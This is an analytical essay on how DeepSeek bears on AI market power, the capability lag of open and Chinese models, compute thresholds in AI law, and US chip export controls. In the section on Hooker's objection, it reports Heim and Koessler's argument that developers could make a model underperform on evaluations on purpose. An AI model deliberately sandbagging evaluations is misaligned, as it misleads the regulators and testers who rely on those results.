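The "no moat" slogan is older than DeepSeek. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier, and volunteers were adapting them on cheap hardware. The engineer claimed they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones of similar quality existed, and he wanted Google to work with open-source developers.

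He drew a conclusion about profit from evidence about imitation. A later SemiAnalysis article, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that even the claim about imitation was premature. It compared open and closed models on four tests that were popular in 2023, such as school mathematics and short programming tasks. On its combined scale, where 100 is the best result of the period, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, the strongest open model of mid-2023, scored 39.9. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, 14 months after the memo. The first to do so was Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model built by Meta rather than by volunteers with $100.

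### Market power and public money

In early 2025, people used DeepSeek to argue for opposite competition policies. *DeepSeek Shows Why Regulators May Be Getting AI Wrong*, an article from the International Center for Law & Economics, contrasted DeepSeek's arrival with competition agencies' warnings the previous December that AI could entrench market power. A Brookings opinion piece (2025) argued that the United States needed more antitrust enforcement and other ways to fund start-ups, because dominant companies hold back innovation.

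Even among critics of the large technology companies, several denied that the companies' moat had ended. EU AI Policy Monitor's *DeepSeek and Trump 2.0*, a newsletter written within days of the stock market fall, accepted that R1 had made spending on chips look more speculative, but warned that R1 did "not spell the end of concentrated market power in AI". Its example was the French company Mistral, which had trained models partly on European public supercomputers but still had to make a deal with Microsoft to serve customers at scale.

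The AI Now Institute, an American policy organisation critical of these companies, made the fullest version of this argument in June 2025. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, gave a chapter to the AI market. In that chapter, the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), they wrote that "DeepSeek's release does not change the current paradigm of cloud company dominance". Their reasoning runs as follows:

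1. AI companies rent or receive their computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and pay for it every time someone uses a model.
2. If computing stays scarce, these three companies profit because they control the supply.
3. If models become efficient, the three can serve each customer more cheaply, and demand grows.
4. If models become interchangeable, customers will choose whatever comes with the software they already use, which the same companies often sell.

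Brennan and colleagues cite the share prices of 27 January as support. On the day Nvidia lost 17%, the shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. That is decent evidence of what investors expected, but one day's prices can't establish who will profit over several years. They also expect much the same winners whether computing becomes scarce or cheap, which makes their argument hard to test. The best test would be a large shift to models that people run on their own phones and servers, since cloud companies earn nothing from those. Brennan and colleagues expect Apple to gain in that case, so even then they would not predict many newcomers. *Heads I Win, Tails I Win*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, also counts the three cloud companies as winners from DeepSeek, because only they cover every stage of production.

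These arguments concern profit and market entry. Brennan and colleagues can accept that DeepSeek quickly copied OpenAI's achievement because they think the advantage lies more in data centres and distribution than in the model. AI Now Institute's *What If Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers* quotes Sarah Myers West, one of the institute's directors, who similarly says that cloud companies dominated AI research for a decade and can bear the cost of large models better than small competitors can. On this view, scale is a moat around the industry even if it does not protect one model from competition with another.

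The same view explains why AI Now cares about public subsidy. If a few companies collect the gains from the data centres, taxpayers should not carry the risk that nobody needs them. Indiana exempts data centres from sales tax on equipment and electricity for up to 50 years. A centre using 1,000 megawatts would pay an estimated $492.6 million a year for electricity, so at the state's rate of 7% the exemption on power alone would cost

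0.07 × $492.6 million × 50 ≈ $1.7 billion

In the AI Now Institute's *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here*, co-director Amba Kak describes the federal government as "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what". DeepSeek slightly strengthens the case against the tax break, since efficient models make it less certain that any given data centre will be needed, but the case would be much the same without it.

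Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, now heads the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In *Frugal AI*, an interview published by AI Now and two partners, Gebru (2026) recalls "two conflicting feelings" about DeepSeek. DeepSeek confirmed her belief that constraint leads to innovation and that well-resourced American companies were not innovating. But she says "DeepSeek was still this large language model paradigm", and she does not want a cheaper ChatGPT. She wants small organisations to build tools for particular tasks and languages, and to share their data and computers.

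Gebru's most useful evidence is about barriers to new competitors. When Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a single translation model for 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told small African language companies to close, saying Facebook had solved the problem. Potential customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. A big company can therefore keep competitors out merely by announcing a large model, whether or not the model works well in Ghana or Ethiopia. Her evidence is stories from company founders, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

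She also says that industry has no incentive to look for methods that need fewer resources, because companies see their data and chip spending as competitive advantages. This is overstated, since American companies clearly do work on efficiency. Her narrower point, that they won't give such research away, is more plausible, though DeepSeek did give its methods away.

### Brundage on monopoly

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, used the same episode to argue about countries. Brundage, in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, maintains that the United States will not have a monopoly on superhuman AI. His argument has four steps:

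1. Building AI that matches and then exceeds people takes two ingredients: scale, meaning computing power and data, and skill, meaning dozens to hundreds of very good researchers and engineers.
2. Whenever OpenAI reached a new level, other companies reached it too, typically within months and at most within a few years. They used similar, fairly simple recipes and usually paid much less.
3. There is therefore no secret ingredient that the United States could protect forever.
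4. China has the skill, has a good deal of scale, and is too committed to be stopped short of a ruinous war.

Brundage accepts that scale matters. He wants strict controls on chip exports, expects that America could have better models and serve more people with them, and allows that it could pull far ahead if automated engineers begin to speed up AI research. But he argues that China would still have very powerful military and economic capabilities in second place, so the two countries will have to cooperate on dangerous capabilities, human control of AI, and rules for military use. He accepts the comparison with Sputnik in the sense that the satellite proved a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it tried, not that the Soviet Union was ahead overall.

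This claim is about imitation and about entry for large states. It has no bearing on whether OpenAI or Anthropic can make money, and it offers little hope to a small company or a poor country. The third step is the weakest, because the past record comes from years when a leading model cost at most tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a published method can still cost too much to follow.

### Amodei's crossover point

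Amodei made nearly the opposite prediction in the same weeks. He argued that R1 had arrived at a "crossover point", when reinforcement learning for reasoning was still cheap enough for any company with a strong pre-trained model. He wrote that it was therefore "temporarily the case that several companies can produce good reasoning models", but he expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as companies spent more on that training.

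He told ChinaTalk that multiple companies would soon produce models of R1's quality very cheaply, and that some of them, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones. He accepted that followers could quickly match a given level of capability, but denied that many companies could keep up as the frontier advanced. Brundage and Amodei also agree that using AI to build better AI could turn a short lead into a long one, but they disagree about whether rising costs will shut out followers before that happens.

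### How to measure a lag

The usual test is the capability lag, which is how many months a follower is behind the frontier. Epoch AI measures it on its Capabilities Index, which fixes GPT-5 at 150 and combines benchmark scores much like the measure Ho and colleagues used.

For example, Epoch AI gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6. The first model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 lagged by about five months. By the day K2.6 was released, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.7, about six points higher. However, K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, and at the top of that range it would have had no lag.

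Because companies release models at intervals, the estimated lag also depends on how one fills the gaps between releases. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three options: count from the next frontier model above the follower, count from the next one below, or fit smooth trend lines to both groups. The article distinguishes this backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one, the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking lag matters more for policy, but estimating it requires a forecast.

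A constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in capability. On a scale like Epoch's,

gap in points ≈ points the frontier gains per month × lag in months

If the lag stays at four months while the frontier's progress doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 points a month, the gap grows from about 3 points to 6. The effect is larger for measures that grow exponentially, such as the length of the software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower four months behind can always handle tasks half as long as the leader's. The difference is 30 minutes when the leader manages one-hour tasks and eight hours when it manages 16-hour tasks. With an eight-month doubling time, the same lag would leave the follower at about 70% of the leader's task length.

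### The crossover prediction against the measured lag

The main estimates differ in what they compare and over which period:

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models and the closed frontier (Epoch AI) | Up to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| The same comparison (Epoch AI) | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
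| Kimi K3 and the American frontier, on Epoch's index (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 and the American frontier, on the Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Amodei's prediction has done poorly so far. If several companies had rapidly lost the ability to build good reasoning models, the lag should have grown a lot in the 18 months after R1. For open-weight models it did grow, as he expected, but only from about three months to four. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the most recent period, so the timing of a single release could explain a one-month difference.

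More companies have come close to the frontier as well. By April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5 came out, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all had models close to its score of 150. R1 had scored 139. Among American companies, Google, Anthropic and even Meta were within a few points of OpenAI. Yet Epoch AI also finds that every model at the very frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

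The evidence from Cloutier and colleagues counts even more against Amodei's position. They divided the history of language models into three periods and timed how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models needed almost 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came out in March 2023. They needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, so the time roughly halved with each period. But there are only three periods, and the team picked the benchmarks partly by taste. The measure also makes open models look closer to the leading closed models than they were. When an updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI and Google had already released stronger reasoning models.

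The true lag is probably longer than these numbers suggest. Developers tune models for public benchmarks, and Moonshot AI's own list of 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 contained no serious mathematics and no safety tests. K3's measured lag varies more than threefold depending on the index used. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong, while Epoch's index also counts hard mathematics, where K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. American companies also hold models back before release. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Comparing release dates leaves out most of that time, unless followers wait just as long.

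Another test is to ask what lag the difference in computing power would predict by itself. 80,000 Hours has put it at 13 months. The equation of Ho and colleagues gives a rough check. A tenfold difference in compute is worth 0.39 on their scale, and the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year, so

0.39 / 0.55 ≈ 0.7 years, or about 8.5 months

The equation gives a lag of 13 months only if the leaders have about 35 times as much compute as the followers. Epoch AI describes the typical difference as tenfold. It roughly estimates that GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, which would correspond to a lag of ten months. The inputs are too uncertain to choose between these figures, but the lags they predict are all well above the four months by which open models have recently trailed. Followers have therefore done better than their compute would suggest, and distillation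 is one likely cause. The seven-month average for Chinese models is much closer to the prediction, but it includes 2023 and 2024, when Chinese companies were still getting started.

Followers can't close the gap completely by copying. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, so a four-month gap is not much longer than the minimum. American companies also read DeepSeek's papers and can copy its methods. Epoch AI concludes that compute remains the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and it expects the difference in compute to grow in the next few years as American companies finish data centres with millions of chips. Chip shortages in China would also increase that difference. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

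So Amodei may have been wrong about the speed and still prove right about the mechanism. A good test is already under way with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and scaling01 estimates at 161 on Epoch's index. Based on the trend of the best Chinese models, scaling01 expects them to reach that level around March 2027, 11 months after the announcement (with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months). If a Chinese model gets there much sooner, Brundage's account will look better. A delay of more than a year would be the first strong evidence for Amodei's.

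### Revenue and the price of entry

R1 was weakest as evidence for the claim about profit, and the leading companies' revenue bears on that claim. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and usage over a year, above $65 billion in August 2026. Nearly all of it was added after May 2025, when the company released its coding tool Claude Code to the general public. During those 15 months, free open-weight models were only three or four months behind the leading models.

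This is strong evidence against the Google engineer's prediction that people would not pay for a closed model. It is also hard to reconcile with the AI Now Institute's description, in June 2025, of an "unproven technology with little market demand". Many customers evidently will pay for a few months' advantage, or for something other than the model. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher in their tests. They attribute their preference partly to the products Anthropic has built around its models. To that extent, Anthropic's advantage comes from its software and has little to do with scale.

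But revenue does not show lasting profit. Epoch AI names research costs as the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable. If a model leads for only a few months, its developer has to recover the cost quickly and then pay for the next one. OpenAI was losing money when R1 appeared, and according to Brennan and colleagues, its cloud partner, Microsoft, has a right to 20% of its revenue. Open models also get a good deal of use now. Fireworks, which runs them for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled in March. Tokens from open models are cheap, so this volume is better evidence of pressure on prices than of how much each company earns.

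Whether newcomers can enter depends on the field. Gebru calculates that DAIR can build a small computing cluster for $400,000, instead of using cloud services that would cost almost $2 million a year, and groups like hers can build a speech or translation tool for one language without OpenAI's permission. Anyone with enough hardware can also adapt an open-weight model. But this depends on a few companies continuing to release their weights, and companies change their minds. Baidu opened its models after R1, while Meta and Alibaba have moved towards closed releases.

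Training a model near the frontier has become harder for newcomers since R1. There are still only a few companies that keep up. The follower that came closest to the frontier in July 2026 did so with Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3.

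## Whether efficient models escape compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union agreed on one in 2023 and California in 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 with less compute than either threshold, and V3 still came close to the best American models. If trailing developers can stay within months of the leaders with a fraction of their compute, laws that use training compute to identify risky models may miss some of the models lawmakers meant to cover.

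### Why laws use training compute

Regulators can't examine every AI model, so they need a quick way to decide which deserve attention, preferably before release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using training compute. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They point out that developers can estimate compute before training starts, since large runs need careful planning anyway. The calculation costs little, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost. They estimate that a final training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small start-ups.

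Heim and Koessler's most important reason for using compute thresholds is that training compute correlates with capability. If methods stay the same, a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model. Compute correlates less closely with risk. More compute tends to reduce error, lower error tends to increase capability, and more capability tends to increase risk, but none of these links is perfect. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

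### The thresholds and the attempts to change them

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, although the developer can try to show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

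In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above these thresholds, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes.

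The EU's threshold appears to be unchanged as of December 2026. The Commission can change it without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when technical progress makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and giving developers a way to contest the classification. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for a threshold of 10²⁶.

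The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change two months later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended much of the Act in July but left the threshold unchanged, since it amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them.

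### V3 under the EU line

V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU line and a thirtieth of the American one. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act, the total also includes all computation that improves a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Training R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3, which brings the total to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With V3's design, DeepSeek could have trained on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used, before reaching the EU line.

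Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold, even though it was the better model.

V3 does not escape the Act altogether, because a model can also qualify in other ways. It qualifies if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. It considers the model's size, data and users, among other things, and a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high market impact. DeepSeek's own benchmark results would have supported a case that V3 qualifies. But there is no fixed test for whether a model is capable enough, whereas anyone can check a compute count against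 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler describe the compute threshold as the most concrete of the routes.

How much this gap matters depends on what V3 could do. If Ball was right that neither o1 nor R1 was capable enough for truly dangerous uses, the EU threshold ranked two models wrongly but did not exclude a dangerous one.

### How fast a fixed line loosens

As methods improve, developers can build more capable models below a fixed compute threshold, and they need less compute to match the capability the threshold originally represented. The table shows both effects for the EU threshold, starting in December 2023. A threefold rate of improvement is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and a sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues.

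| Date | A 10²⁵ FLOP run in 2023 terms, at 3× a year | Compute for the 2023 capability, at 3× | A 10²⁵ FLOP run in 2023 terms, at 6× a year | Compute for the 2023 capability, at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| December 2025 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| December 2026 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²² |

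At the threefold rate, a developer in December 2024 needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is V3's training compute, to match a 2023 model trained at the 10²⁵ threshold. A regulator who expected only ordinary progress could therefore have predicted in 2023 that, about a year later, a model trained with V3's compute would fall below the threshold yet match the models it was meant to cover. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP delays this, but its tenfold margin lasts only about two years at the threefold rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate.

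The later rows are less certain. Estimates of yearly efficiency growth vary widely, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements save less in small runs, so the last figures in the table, which are for the smallest runs, are probably too low.

Rising training budgets can push more models above a fixed compute threshold even as efficiency gains let stronger models stay below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶.

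Whether a regulator should raise or lower the line depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler interpret the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities as referring to whichever models are most advanced at the time. They put the growth of training compute at about four times a year. A line that followed the frontier at that rate would reach

10²⁵ × 4³ = 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

by December 2026. If the purpose is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the line must fall instead, to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP or less on the figures in the table. These two answers differ by a factor of at least 1,700.

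Heim and Koessler also see reasons to lower the threshold more slowly than efficiency rises. Defences may improve, and society may learn to cope with a given level of capability. A lower threshold would also impose costs on start-ups and academics, whom it was supposed to spare. France and Germany's request for a higher threshold makes sense as relief for their companies, but it would make it easier for efficient models like V3 to stay below it.

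### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

Five months before V3 appeared, Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her argument has five main parts:

1. The relationship between compute and risk changes quickly, because better data, better training methods and computation at the time of use can replace training compute.
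2. Researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale.
3. The laws do not define precisely enough how to count FLOP, which leaves loopholes.
4. Governments have not explained which future risks they have in mind, and their thresholds leave out almost all the models in use, some of which already do harm.
5. A fixed number will therefore soon be in the wrong place, if it was ever in the right one.

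She adds that no policy had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a larger or smaller number. One of her historical examples resembles DeepSeek's case. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team performed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Most of Hooker's evidence from language models compares parameter counts. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. But the thresholds in the laws are measured in operations, and a small model trained on much more text can use as much compute as a larger one. Hooker headed the research laboratory of Cohere, an AI company, and two of the small models in her examples were Cohere's. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* later presented her case to policymakers.

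Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. They argue that compute should serve only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators examine, and that evaluations should then determine what safety measures each model needs. If a model above the threshold proves harmless, its developer should be able to drop the precautions. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment. They think evaluations are unsuitable as the first filter because a developer can run them only once a model exists, and can choose favourable tests or make the model underperform on purpose.

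DeepSeek's models are better evidence for Hooker's first premise than she had in 2024. V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B with an eleventh of the training operations, the unit that the laws use. R1 then gained a great deal of reasoning ability from very little extra training. V3 also supports her fifth premise, at least for the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler largely agree with her on that premise, since they expect thresholds to need regular updates.

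The releases did not test her other premises, because a single successful model reveals little about whether researchers can predict new abilities and has no bearing on what governments should explain. V3 does show why the counting rules matter. Someone who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters for every token would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and place the model above the EU threshold. There is no sign that DeepSeek manipulated the count. V3 also did not show that compute is unrelated to capability, since DeepSeek still needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train it.

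DeepSeek's models weaken the argument that compute thresholds are only a first filter before evaluation. Evaluation can clear a harmless model that the threshold flags, but it can't catch a model that the threshold misses. A regulator would test Llama 3.1 405B and could then release Meta from the duties that apply above the threshold, but it wouldn't automatically test DeepSeek-V3, which was the stronger model.

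A compute threshold can still give early warning of the first model with a new ability, but it is a poor way to find later models that reach the same level with less compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. V3 is compatible with this because it nearly matched models that already existed. Small systems can also do harm, for instance by discriminating in hiring, and Heim and Koessler would leave that to rules that don't depend on compute.

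### Reasoning at the time of use

Training compute does not include the computation a model does when it answers questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that people could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it by letting it compute for longer. The EU's count covers only activities before deployment, so it leaves this computation out.

The amounts involved can be tiny compared with training. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored about 11 points higher on AIME 2024 when the most common of 64 answers counted instead of a single attempt. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the 64 attempts at one problem cost

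2 × 32 billion × 10,000 × 64 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This is roughly a hundred-millionth of the compute used to pre-train the model, so adding it to the training total would make no visible difference. A separate limit on use would depend on what each customer does with the model, which the developer can't know in advance.

*Position*, a June 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This shows that a modest amount of extra computation can reverse the models' order on particular tasks.

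Models eventually stop benefiting from longer computation at inference, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. Reinforcement learning has raised this limit, however, so the cheap extra training that turned V3 into R1 also made V3's training compute a less reliable guide to what people could do with the model.

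### Distillation and the New York clause

Distillation is another way to stay under a training-compute threshold. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a developer who uses less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a student model nearly as capable as its larger teacher. Fenwick thinks the EU could still classify the student by its capabilities. Recital 111 counts the generation of synthetic data, so the compute used to produce the teacher's answers probably counts toward the student's total. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

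DeepSeek's final stage of training for its 32-billion-parameter student model added less than 0.1% to the compute that Alibaba had used to train the base model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning in general takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, and lists it with distillation and computation at the time of use as ways that thresholds become less effective.

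New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the RAISE Act, a frontier-model safety law it passed in June 2025. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version that the governor signed that December covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered models that a developer had made from them by "knowledge distillation", if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The definition of distillation included training on the larger model's output, so the law could apply to a developer who didn't have that model's weights.

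The clause's $5 million minimum would have excluded all the well-known distilled models of early 2025, none of which cost more than a few thousand dollars to distill. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours, almost as many as V3's entire training used. The models distilled from R1 would have been exempt even without the minimum, because R1 itself was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The minimum presumably protected universities and small companies, but it also exempted the cheap copying that made distillation a problem for thresholds.

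The distillation clause is probably not in the final law. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed amendments she had negotiated with the legislature, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which gives these dates, describes a final definition based on training compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds the scope of the New York and California laws largely identical, and California's law has no distillation clause. The National Law Review described the clause as part of the amended law, but its article came out before the amendments passed.

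### Gains outside the model

Goemans and colleagues extend the objection beyond compute thresholds. Most AI rules assume that training largely determines what a model can do. The paper describes three kinds of improvement that come later:

- *Inference gain* comes from more computation at the time of use.
- *Systems gain* comes from the tools and software that people build around a model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown security flaw.
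- *Asset gain* comes from things that the developer does not have, such as classified data or military hardware.

These gains are a problem for Heim and Koessler's second step as well as their first. A developer who tests a model before release can't foresee every tool that others will build for it. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code to misuse it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit.

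The paper collects examples but does not measure how much recent progress came from outside the model. Goemans and colleagues accept that better base models may remain the main constraint, and they want to add to existing rules rather than replace them. Several of them work for a company that has to follow such rules, although the extra oversight they propose would not obviously reduce its burden. The point most relevant to DeepSeek is that extra computation at the time of use narrows the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose developers can do less to prevent misuse.

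### Other ways to find risky models

A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered V3. In 2024, Heim and Koessler called a threshold below the frontier very cautious. They said it leaves a wide margin of safety but also burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. They also mention a threshold that automatically stays at a tenth of the largest training run. That threshold would not have covered V3, because Llama 3.1 405B alone would have put it at 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly above V3, and any larger run would have raised it further.

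Hooker prefers a threshold that covers a certain percentage of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. If the index included benchmark scores, V3 would have ranked high. But developers would learn whether they had crossed the threshold only after training, and those who wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to score badly. Effective compute would in principle correct for efficiency, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

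Users are easier to count, and DeepSeek's app would have attracted attention quickly when it reached the top of the App Store. But by then anyone could download the weights. A count of registered users also leaves out everyone who runs the model on their own hardware.

A law can also attach duties to the developer. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) discussed this approach a month after R1, as a response to efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning. New York's amended law partly adopts it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that revenue now determines which companies count as large developers with additional duties. The revenue test applies only to frontier developers, however, and a company must still have trained a model above the compute threshold to be one, so DeepSeek would not have qualified with V3, whatever its revenue.

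Total spending on AI research or chips would be a better criterion for a company like DeepSeek. If estimates of its hardware are even roughly right, the company had spent more than $500 million, which one cheap training run would not have hidden. Regulators would need access to the accounts, which is hard to get from a foreign company. Cloud companies could help detect heavy use of a model on rented chips, and Goemans and colleagues propose oversight of cloud services, among other measures. In December 2024, a rule that combined a compute threshold with a spending threshold could have covered both the American leaders and DeepSeek. It would still have missed the university teams who made reasoning models for a few hundred dollars, because their computing and budgets were both too small to stand out.

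## What DeepSeek showed about chip export controls

Compute thresholds apply only to developers within a government's legal reach. DeepSeek is outside that of the United States, which therefore tries to limit Chinese AI by restricting the chips that Nvidia and other companies may sell to China. These export controls began in October 2022. Two years later, DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips that had been legal to sell to China. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, while others concluded that they now mattered more.

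### Which chips China could buy

The first rules covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on how fast it calculates and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia made the H800, which calculates as fast but exchanges data more slowly. Lennart Heim, who had joined Koessler in arguing for compute thresholds and later worked at the research organisation RAND, thinks officials set the second limit wrongly. According to TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025), a summary of an interview with him, officials knew about the mistake within a month but took a year to fix it.

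| Nvidia chip | Compared with the H100 | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Older and slower | Legal until October 2022 |
| H100 | – | Never legal |
| H800 | As fast, with slower connections | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 6.7 times slower at calculation, but with fast memory | Legal until April 2025, then again by licence from that summer |
| H200 | As fast, with more memory | By licence from January 2026; Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |

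The H800's slower connections made more work for DeepSeek but probably did not slow it down much. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, data moved at 160 gigabytes per second between chips in the same machine and at 50 between machines. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, for this traffic. It would have had to set some aside on H100s too, because Nvidia had slowed only the links inside each machine. Heim (2025) judges in *The Rise of DeepSeek* that the H800 performs about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes.

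### The argument that the controls failed

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes the best-developed case against the controls. Its argument has four steps:

1. The United States wanted the controls to slow Chinese AI.
2. DeepSeek came close to the American frontier while they were in force.
3. Because Chinese engineers could not get enough chips, they looked for efficient methods that American companies, with plenty of chips, had less reason to seek.
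4. Once China can make leading chips itself, it will have both the chips and the methods.

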